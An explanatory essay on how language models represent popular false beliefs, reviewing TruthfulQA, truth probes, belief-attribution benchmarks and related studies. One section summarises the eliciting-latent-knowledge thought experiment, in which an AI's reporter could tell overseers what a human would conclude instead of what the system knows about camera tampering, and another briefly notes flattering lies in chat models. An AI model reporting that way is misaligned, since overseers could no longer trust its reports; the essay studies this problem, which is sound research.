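# How language models represent popular false beliefs: as what people think or as what is true

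## What it means to hold a myth as a belief rather than a fact

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until those probabilities match a huge collection of human writing. That writing contains many mistakes, some of them very popular, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) uses this claim as an example question for truthfulness tests and includes the correction that brain scans show almost every region at work during everyday activity.

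A popular false belief, or myth, is a false claim that many people believe or repeat. In training text, some writers assert the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, while others report it as a mistake, often repeating it word for word to reject it. People who know the claim is false usually also know that many others believe it, and they easily keep the two facts separate. It is less obvious that a text predictor would do the same. A model endorses a claim when it treats the claim as true in its own answers or reasoning. It attributes a claim when it treats the claim as something a person or group believes, whether or not the claim is true.

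The kind of model being tested matters. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it continues the text, which might mean an answer, three more questions, or a forum argument. A chat model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant. In one common method, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the original model until the second model rates its outputs highly.

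*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that an internal state counts as a belief only if truth is the standard for judging it. A false belief is defective, but nothing is wrong with imagining yourself as head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't one. The internal states of a base model exist to predict text, so a false one is not defective if it predicts text well. Human feedback can reward truthfulness, and on the paper's account the internal states of a chat model can then take on truth as a standard and count as beliefs. This is a decent argument about the word "belief", but base models can still be tested for endorsement and attribution. Those terms concern how a model uses a claim, and a base model can use a claim as true or as somebody's opinion, whether or not its internal states are called beliefs.

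### Three possible states

A language model could have stored the claim that people use only 10% of their brains as a fact, in the same way as the boiling point of water. It could instead have stored two separate facts, that many people believe the claim and that the claim is false. Or it could have no fixed representation of whether the claim is true and produce whatever fits the context, such as the myth after a self-help blurb and the correction after a neuroscience lecture. Which of these applies could vary from myth to myth within the same model.

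The table gives the result each state predicts on five tests. The last test uses a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. A hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text.

| Test | Claim stored as a fact | Claim stored as a common belief, and as false | No settled view |
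|---|---|---|---|
| "How much of our brains do we use?" | About 10% | Nearly all, unless the surrounding text calls for the myth | Whatever the surrounding text makes likely |
| "Is it true that we use only 10%?" | Yes | No | Yes or no, depending on wording and context |
| "Do many people believe that we use only 10%?" | Yes | Yes | Probably yes, since the question hints at it |
| "What would someone who believes it say?" | "We use only 10%" | "We use only 10%" | "We use only 10%" |
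| Truth probe applied to the claim | Groups it with true statements | Groups it with false statements, whoever is speaking | Moves with the surrounding text |

Asking a model what a believer would say is close to useless on its own, because the question contains the answer and any model that can copy a phrase will pass. Asking whether many people believe the claim isn't much better, because people generally believe facts, so a model that represents the claim as fact should also answer yes.

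Asking a model whether many people believe a claim becomes useful when the tester also asks whether the claim is true. A model that stores the claim as a fact should not answer "yes, many people believe it" and "no, it isn't true". A model with no settled view might give both answers because of how the questions are phrased, so a careful tester repeats them after an article that accepts the claim, after a sceptical article, and with no article. It also helps to ask about a falsehood that hardly anyone believes, such as that we use only 10% of our livers. If the model answers that many people believe that too, it is just agreeing with questions.

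The bare question in the top row is the most likely to mislead. A base model could have the myth stored as false and still answer "about 10%", because it is continuing a text that resembles those where that answer comes next. Unfortunately, the best-known evidence about models and myths consists of answers to bare questions.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They include what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot and whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because its training text made them likely. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 said that knuckle-cracking may give you arthritis, plausibly because it had learned its training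 text very well, whereas it got 1,241 × 123 wrong because it had failed to learn multiplication from that text.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. Claims that hold only within a tradition or belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", count as false. "Astrologers say that Libras have friendly personalities" should count as true, since astrologers do say this. An answer that leaves out "astrologers say that" endorses the belief instead of attributing it, so it counts as false.

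An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" counts as fully truthful. The best model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human score was 94%, but it came from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet. The 58% doesn't measure how often GPT-3 is truthful on everyday questions, because the test was built to be hard for GPT-3 in particular. Lin and colleagues threw out draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, kept 437, and used what they had learned to write 380 more.

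Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% for the human participant. Changing the prompt considerably affected how often GPT-3 was truthful, but had no significant effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative. So the prompt that encouraged truthfulness seems mostly to have produced more uninformative answers. If GPT-3 had stored these myths as false and was repeating them only to match the surrounding text, asking for the truth should have produced more corrections. This is only weak evidence that it hadn't stored them as false, since a different prompt might have worked better.

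Larger models generally did worse, and this finding drew the most attention. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3's answer was that it would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest GPT-3's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. To check whether odd phrasing had caused the larger models' errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these new questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Both results favour imitation as the explanation.

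A model that takes the bad-luck claim for a fact gives the same answer as a model continuing a page about superstitions, so the answers don't show what the models had stored. Lin and colleagues say in a footnote that, given the interpretability research of the day, it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer.

Those scores are now out of date. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) released a version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to a human baseline, although nobody had measured people on that version. The most capable models now often scored highest, and even base models seemed to improve with size. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that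 much of the improvement came from assistant training.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) tries to reconcile the old trend with the new one. Across 63 base models from 16 families, TruthfulQA scores typically fall as models grow to a certain size, then rise. The turning point varies from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and two families with carefully selected training data show no fall. Some of these turning points are based on very little data (the 7-billion one comes from a family of three models). GPT-3 also fits the pattern badly, since it did worst at 175 billion parameters, far beyond any of these turning points. This may be partly because the questions were filtered against that exact model.

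Both high and low scores on TruthfulQA are now hard to interpret. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, call the test saturated because its questions have entered training data, so a model may have seen the answers. The best result on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, but Namjoo and colleagues report that it came from an 8-billion-parameter model, so it tells you very little about the strongest models. When Bang and colleagues checked the errors of a large Llama model on an older multiple-choice version, they found more than 200 items, about a quarter of the test, where the scoring may have marked a correct response wrong. One question asks what visionaries in California took to get all their ideas. A Llama model, free to answer in its own words, began by saying that the user was probably thinking of a stereotype about LSD. This answer correctly presents the claim as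 something people believe, but the test counted the question as a failure.

### Reporting the truth or predicting what people say

A chat model that answers "no, that's a myth" may have stored the claim as false, or it may have worked out what a sensible person would say next and given that as its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the standard form of this problem in a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond.

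The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans tamper with the camera, so it still shows a diamond after the diamond is gone. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. So the developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the system's internal computations, and train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened.

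Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the system represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that. In the simple training cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and the training data can't distinguish them. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes.

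The 10% claim raises the same problem as the diamond. A readout that tracks truth and one that predicts what an ordinary member of the public would say both give "true" for the claim that Paris is in France. For a myth, the first gives "false" and the second gives "true". Myths are convenient for research because anyone can look up what brain scans show, whereas nobody outside the system in the diamond story can check the answer.

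A well-known, debunked myth can help distinguish a readout of truth from one of popular opinion, but not from one of expert opinion, because the experts are right about the myth. For example, a readout that predicts what an encyclopedia editor would say would also label as false the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Labelling mistakes also matter when people rate a chat model's answers, because raters who believe a myth will reward answers that repeat it.

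### Hidden states, truth probes and AUROC

A model's answers depend on the role it is playing and on the page it seems to be continuing, so researchers also look at its internal numbers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long, and this list is the hidden state, written *h*. To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements already known to be true or false, runs them through the model and saves *h* from one layer. With several of their models, Namjoo and colleagues averaged the final layer's hidden states over the whole text to get one list per statement. The usual probe then computes

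score = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The dot means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding the results. The constant *b* shifts the total, and sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. For example, if the hidden state has just two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), with weights *w* = (0.8, 0.6) and *b* = −0.5, the total is 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.5. The score is then about 0.62, which weakly favors "true". Logistic regression, the standard fitting method, chooses *w* and *b* so that the true statements in the training set score near 1 and the false ones near 0.

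The difference-of-means version skips the fitting. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

*w* = mean(true) − mean(false)

Setting *b* = −*w* · (mean(true) + mean(false))/2 puts the cutoff halfway between the two averages. In both versions, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, which researchers call the truth direction. But a probe finds whatever separates the true sentences from the false ones, which could be truth, general acceptance, or merely wording. In TruthfulQA, for example, the true answers contain more negations than the false ones.

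Training a probe on uncontroversial facts before applying it to the 10% claim keeps myths out of the training set, but it doesn't separate truth from general belief. Everyone agrees about uncontroversial facts, so "true" and "generally believed" give the same labels throughout the training set. As with the diamond reporter, the data don't determine which of the two the probe learns to track.

Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC. It is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC needs no cutoff between "true" and "false", which helps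 when a probe's scores all run high or all run low.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that a classifier tends to score false answers above true ones. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.311 on TruthfulQA's matched answers for a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it scored the false answer higher about two times in three. A probe that tracked popular belief would also fall below 0.5 on a set of myths and their corrections. However, the paper attributes this result to the classifier giving higher scores to confident phrasing, since the myths sound more confident than the hedged truths.

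A probe can also have a high AUROC and still be wrong about every myth in a test set. Suppose the set has 100 true statements and 100 false ones, including five myths. If the probe ranks the five myths above every true statement and the other 95 false statements below every true one, its AUROC is 0.95. Testing a probe on myths therefore requires scoring them separately.

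## How training on human text could teach a model to separate the two

Nobody labels the statements in a base model's training text as true or false, so a model will learn to track truth only if doing so improves its predictions. Tracking truth can help because a writer who gets one thing wrong is more likely to get other things wrong.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that careful sources write 30% of the text, and that when they discuss the subject of a given myth they state the myth 5% of the time and correct it otherwise. The remaining sources write 70% of the text and state the myth 60% of the time. The share of passages that state the myth is then

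0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.435

A model that tracks only popularity would predict the myth with a probability of 43.5% everywhere. Using the earlier part of the document allows more accurate predictions. If the document has already stated one similar myth, the chance that its source is careful drops from 30% to 0.015/0.435, or about 3%, and the chance that the document states the next myth rises to 0.034 × 0.05 + 0.966 × 0.60, or about 58%. If the document has instead corrected a similar myth, the chance that it states the next one falls.

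| Earlier in the document | Chance that the source is careful | Chance that it states the next myth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 30% | 43.5% |
| One similar myth | 3% | 58% |
| One correction | 50% | 32% |
| Three corrections | 85% | 13% |

To make these predictions, the model has to represent what kind of source a text comes from and which claims careful sources make. Sorting claims by who makes them, rather than by how often they appear, gives the model much of what it needs to separate truth from popularity.

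A bare question such as "How much of our brains do we use?" carries no such cue, so the best prediction is still a 43.5% chance of the myth, however well the model has sorted the claims. Tracking sources also doesn't help if errors are unrelated, so that a writer who is wrong about brains is no more likely to be wrong about lightning. And if the careful sources repeat the myth too, tracking them leads the model to the myth.

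### A one-layer model that learns to detect false statements

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that truth directions arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They looked for this pattern in 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled the events. About 2.1% of the definite labels were "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is thin support, because the label marks events reported as not having happened. It would apply to a cancelled concert in an accurate report, but not to a myth confidently stated as fact.

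The rest of their case is stronger. They built artificial data in which each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example might be France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both at random, which might give France, Lima, Japan, Oslo. A model that has memorized the correct pairs can use the first pair to work out which kind of example it is reading. With a very large number of possible attributes, this reduces the average cost of predicting the last token by

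H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is one bit when half the examples are true, about 0.08 bits when 99% are true, and zero when all are true.

Ravfogel and colleagues then analyzed a model with a single layer, where an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the current hidden state. After training, it works roughly like this:

1. The token "France" adds the stored answer, "Paris", to the hidden state.
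2. The attribute that actually follows subtracts itself.
3. If the two match, they cancel. If they don't, both leave something behind, and the hidden state is longer (in the geometric sense).
4. A normalization step rescales every hidden state to the same length. After a false pair, the leftovers take up part of that length, so everything else shrinks, including the signal for "Tokyo".

The model is therefore confident about the second attribute after a true pair and unsure after a false one. A linear probe can easily detect this difference, since even a number that starts out identical in every example ends up smaller after a false pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without the rescaling, no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at the attribute token in this model.

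A one-layer model learned in two phases when all its parts were trained on data in which 99% of the examples were true. Within 1,000 batches it had memorized the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false pair. A probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after false pairs. This order makes sense because a model can't detect a mismatch with an answer it hasn't stored. The separation still appeared when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two phases.

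Pretrained models behave partly as the theory predicts. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the hidden states at one layer tended to raise the correct ending's probability again. However, a model that just continues the prompt's pattern would also do worse after false sentences, so the first result doesn't show that the training data had the proposed structure.

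Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved checkpoints from throughout training. At step 1,000 it completed under 1% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true had an AUROC of 0.47. These figures rose to 66% and 0.75 by step 20,000, and to 88% and 0.83 by the last step, 143,000. The two phases overlapped heavily, and normalization didn't seem to create the signal, which built up gradually over many layers. Prediction alone can produce a truth direction, as it did in the one-layer model, but large models probably produce theirs in some other way.

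### Why a dominant myth could end up on the wrong side

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth that pretrained models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". In their artificial data, this is the same as being correct, because the wrong attributes are scattered over hundreds of options and the correct one is always the most frequent. Myths aren't scattered like this. For example, people who are wrong about how much of the brain we use mostly give the same figure.

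Suppose the less careful sources in the invented example state the myth 80% of the time instead of 60%, so that it appears in 57.5% of passages. If the one-layer model stored the most frequent answer, it would store the myth. Reading the myth would then produce a match and reading the correction a mismatch, so the truth direction would misclassify both. But the text would still contain the information needed to classify them correctly, since one correction lowers the chance of the next myth from 57.5% to about 30%. A model that grouped claims by what they appear alongside could still put this myth with the other myths. The artificial data can't show which would happen, because its most frequent attribute is also the one that appears alongside other correct attributes.

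Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when the text gives no cue about reliability. He trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave it 59%, even when measured against every error the generator could have made. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent rule for each type of problem, the correct solution got 49%, about what copying the frequencies would produce.

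When the wrong solutions followed a consistent rule, the model's preference depended on how common they were. It preferred them in 72% of comparisons when they made up 60% of the examples, and in 90% when they made up 80%. The model slightly preferred the correct answer to one other kind of consistent error, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Maths problems also differ greatly from folk beliefs about the brain. But a myth is much more like a consistent false rule than like random errors, so these results are a reason to take the majority problem seriously.

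The same problem limits the idea that models benefit from the wisdom of crowds. *Transcendence* (2024) explains how a chess model can outplay every player whose games it learned from. The model in effect takes a majority vote, which removes mistakes that only some players make. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right. It answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts made different mistakes.

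Voting fails when most people make the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still learn the truth if people write more about what they understand, as neuroscientists presumably do about brains. With enough such specialists, their models got nearly every fact right, even when each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. But the experiment, as they describe it, generated each specialist's errors independently, so it didn't test whether specialists can overcome a false belief that many people share.

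In real training runs, this separation doesn't seem to stabilize early. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3. Each prompt gave examples of obviously true or false claims, followed by either a misconception ("Frogs are reptiles") or a surprising truth, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper. Accuracy repeatedly jumped and collapsed between checkpoints, although scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. Some of this may come from the model copying the previous answer. In the sample prompts, two true examples precede the misconception and two false ones precede the surprising truth, so a model that only copied would get both wrong.

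### Grouping speakers by how truthful they are

If frequency isn't enough, a model needs a way to tell good sources from bad ones. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group speakers into truthful and untruthful ones, then apply the grouping to subjects it has never seen a particular speaker write about.

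Their evidence from a real model came from testing Alpaca, an early chat model, on TruthfulQA. A probe that used only the question's hidden states predicted better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, though not reliably (its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65%). This suggests that the question gives the model a cue about what kind of speaker to imitate.

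Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. An automatic grader rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. Alpaca couldn't have learned the new answers from the training questions, so the training had changed something more general.

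That could have been a shift towards truthful speakers, or just a habit of saying "no", which is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, according to the paper. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31%, so what the model learned did affect its answers to new questions, but the evidence is clearer that it learned to repeat falsehoods than that it learned to avoid them.

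Joshi and colleagues trained a model on artificial arithmetic text so that they could control what the text contained. Each operator had a "true" and a "false" meaning, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. When some speakers used the true meanings for nearly all operators, the model predicted true answers from a truthful speaker even on an operator it had never seen that speaker use. When each speaker used the true meanings for a different set of operators, the model predicted false answers from the most truthful speaker.

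The model with a truthful group also represented both answers at once. Probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever speaker the equation came from. They were far less accurate at recovering the answer to an unrelated operation. The model seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the speaker, which is quite close to storing a myth as what some people say.

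But this doesn't show that the model represented one of the answers as true. In the first version of the experiment, two speakers were mostly right and two were mostly wrong, and the generator assigned the labels "true" and "false" at random, so swapping them would produce the same kind of data. A model can learn from this data that the speakers form two groups, but not which group is usually right. Human text is less symmetrical, because facts about the world affect what people write about many other subjects. For example, a model that represents most of the brain as being in use can more easily predict accounts of how strokes in different places affect people. That advantage is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

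### Whether a base model contains only simulated speakers

A common objection is that all of this gives a base model only the ability to simulate speakers, not a view of its own. If so, a probe might find what the average person or an encyclopedia would say, but nothing more.

The usual reply is that a model can combine many sources instead of copying any one speaker. If it gives more weight to reliable sources, as a good aggregator of forecasts does, the result can be more accurate than nearly all of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, provide some evidence that training can produce such weights. They trained a model on definitions that matched made-up names to famous people, each starting with a random string that marked its source. Definitions with one string always agreed with the other training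 data, and definitions with a second string never did.

The model then trained on new definitions, where only the strings indicated which were reliable. When it later answered questions, it relied more on definitions from the reliable source. The effect was small. On a more direct test, the model did better with a new string than with the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. Still, the source of a statement affected how much the model learned from it.

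The reply shows that a base model could do more than imitate individual speakers, but not that it has one settled opinion. In the invented example, a model that weighted its sources perfectly would still give the myth a 43.5% chance after a bare question, because that is the correct prediction of the text. But the model could store a distinction between the claims that careful sources make and the claims that others make. If that distinction stays the same whoever is speaking, it could serve many of the same purposes as a view about what is true, even if the model has no speaker of its own. Experiments that give a model a role can test whether the distinction stays the same.

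Assistant training could then make the model answer as a careful source by default, without teaching it any new facts about brains. It may also change how the model represents truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that after further training, lies that flatter the user are farther from other kinds of lie in the model's hidden states than they were in the base model. So a probe result from a base model may not hold for the chat model built from it.

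## Asking the model who believes a false claim

A direct way to test attribution is to tell a model what somebody believes and then ask it what that person believes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this called KaBLE. It has 13,000 questions, made by using 1,000 sentences, half true and half false, in each of 13 tasks. Some tasks ask whether the sentence is true, and others ask what James or Mary believes. The most revealing task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The model can choose yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is yes whether or not X is true.

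On average, the models in the 2024 paper were right 92.1% of the time when the claim was true. When it was false, they were right 80.7% of the time about a third person's belief, but only 54.4% of the time about the user's own.

A 2025 journal version covers 24 models. According to its press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), newer models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and anything released after it) were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, only slightly better than the 38.6% for older models. For third-person beliefs, the drop was only 1.6% for newer models and 15.5% for older ones. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and that of the reasoning model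 DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

These results don't seem to come from an inability to represent false beliefs, because the newer models were right about Mary's false beliefs 95% of the time. When asked about truth, they also said that 91.5% of the false claims were false. DeepSeek R1 was clearly using its own judgment of the claim to answer questions about what the user believed. If we count "yes, you believe that" as "true" and any other answer as "false", its answers correctly classify over 90% of the true claims and about 86% of the false ones.

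### Altered facts instead of myths

Suzgun and colleagues made KaBLE's 500 false claims by changing details in true sentences, and didn't select any for being popular. One is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, which presumably nobody has ever believed. A few of the others may match common mistakes by accident, but Lin and colleagues' TruthfulQA questions would be a better source of popular myths.

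This matters because models could do better or worse on myths than on altered facts. The 10% claim should be an easy belief to attribute because so many people state it. But models could also be more prone to correct a famous myth than an odd claim about a pope.

In Stanford University's interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the study's leaders, imagines telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. He says the model asks for clarification and explains that the claim is a myth, instead of answering "10%". This is an illustration, so it doesn't measure how often models respond this way to well-known myths.

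Truth and popularity also coincide for altered facts, as they do for the uncontroversial facts used to train truth probes. KaBLE can therefore show that a model's view of a claim interferes with its answer about the user, but not whether that view follows truth or popularity.

### Answering a different question

It is odd to say that you believe X and then ask "Do I believe that X?", and someone who does this in ordinary life probably wants to know whether they are right. Dolan reports that changing the question to "Do I really believe" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan suggests that models may be relying on superficial patterns, but "really" does invite a person to think again, so some of these errors are reasonable readings of a bad question.

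Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this explanation with KaBLE's 1,000 claims. They replaced "believe" with 18 expressions and ran ten open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each expression, they subtracted the models' accuracy on false claims from their accuracy on true ones. The gap was 28 percentage points for "believe". It was largest for "I vaguely remember", at 50 points, and almost as large for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14 points, meaning the models were more accurate on false claims.

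The negative gap is good evidence that the models were checking facts. Suppose a user doubts a claim and asks, "Do I seriously doubt that?" A model that answers by checking the claim will wrongly say no when the claim is true, because there is no reason to doubt it, and correctly say yes when the claim is false. A general difficulty with false claims would have produced a positive gap here too.

The 50-point gap is less convincing, because many English speakers would say that you can't remember something that didn't happen. A model that answers "no, you don't remember that" may be following this usage rather than confusing two tasks. That explanation doesn't work for "certain", since people are often certain of things that are false. Stated confidence had a similar effect. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims stayed at 73% or above when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident.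 At 100% confidence, it dropped by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model.

Nguyen and Salim also looked at the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Another model sorted 9,000 samples by strategy, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 82.5% of a smaller set. In about 43% of the samples, the model checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, the models were right 25.1% of the time when they had checked and 75.8% when they hadn't. This is only a correlation, as Nguyen and Salim acknowledge, because a confusing prompt could cause both the fact-checking and the wrong answer.

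They therefore changed the instructions. In one version, they told the model that its "job is not fact checking" and that it should answer the question about the user's stated belief. The other versions allowed or required fact-checking. The table shows average accuracy on false claims, in percent.

| Expression | No extra instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking allowed | Fact-checking forbidden |
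|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Even the instruction that merely allowed fact-checking helped a little. All three instructions mentioned "the user's stated belief", so part of the improvement probably came from making the question clearer.

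The models differed much more than the averages suggest. With "believe" and no extra instruction, Gemma 3 27B answered correctly for 97% of the false beliefs and Llama 3.3 70B for 93%, leaving little confusion to fix. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B answered correctly for only 33%, which rose to 96% when the prompt forbade fact-checking. The smallest Llama model answered correctly for only 41% of the true beliefs, so its problem was evidently more basic.

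In their last experiment, Nguyen and Salim examined attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens. In nine of the ten models, attention from the end of the prompt to a false claim was significantly higher when the model went on to answer wrongly. They then reduced the attention from the answer to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. In the other nine models, the effect was tiny, mixed or harmful. Attention to the claim seems to cause some of the errors in one model, and it's unclear why the others didn't show the same effect.

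Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can attribute a false belief but often answer whether the claim is true instead. This is probably right for the larger models, since it explains the reversed gap for "doubt" and fits the high scores on third-person beliefs in the earlier study. But the instruction experiment is flawed because the right answer was always "yes". An instruction that just made models say yes more often would also have raised their scores. Accuracy on true claims rose too, from 86.2% to 94.5% for the four belief verbs. The researchers moved "Yes" to different places in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word itself. They needed some questions with the answer "no", such as "I believe that we use only 10% of our brains. Do I believe that we use half?"

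The question format could also lower scores on a task where the answer is always yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that putting English questions into yes/no form biased models towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. This bias can't explain the whole gap, since models rarely said no when the belief was true, but it might change the answer when a model is already close to even between yes and no.

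Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A model can answer "Do I believe that X?" correctly by noticing that the question repeats the previous sentence, and about 17% of the reasoning samples did that. The prompt also states who believes what, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model knows, without being told, that a large part of the public believes a particular myth.

### Estimating what a population believes

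A model that has stored the 10% claim as a common belief should be able to estimate roughly how many people believe it. One could test this by asking a model what share of people believe each of a set of myths and comparing its answers with survey results. There is little direct evidence of this kind. None of the studies below makes this comparison, although several come close in some respects.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) examines a false belief that people hold about each other. Worldwide, 69% of people say they would give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people guess that only 43% would. Four models predicted what people in each of 125 countries think about everyone else's willingness to give. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by an average of 7.6 percentage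 points. When the prompt also gave the true share of willing people, its error fell to about 5.4 points.

To use the true share properly, a model has to keep it separate from what people believe the share to be. Two of the models did this poorly. GPT-4o mini's average error rose from 9.0 to 13.8 points when it received the true figure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 13.0 to 14.9. Both kept their estimates of public perception too close to the truth. This looks like a numerical version of the mistake in KaBLE, where models let the facts affect their answers about beliefs.

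Claude's success may not require much understanding of people. A simple regression on the same country data was about as accurate, so a rule such as "people guess much lower than the truth" can produce much of that accuracy. Swapping the names of countries while keeping their data made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were working from the figures in the prompt rather than recalling survey results. A model can't apply such a rule to myths about brains or lightning, because they have no true percentage to subtract from.

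The closest comparison for a broader range of statements is *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025). It asked 35 chat models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and, in a separate chat, whether most other people would. The 2,046 human participants each answered the same questions about 50 of the statements. The models' two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly for aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

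This doesn't establish that models assume everyone thinks as they do, because the statements include ones like "A grain of sand is very small", where a good forecaster would also give the same answer about what is true and what most people believe. Only statements on which the model and the majority disagree can show whether the model's own view biases its prediction. A collection of everyday knowledge doesn't contain many of those, but a set of popular myths would.

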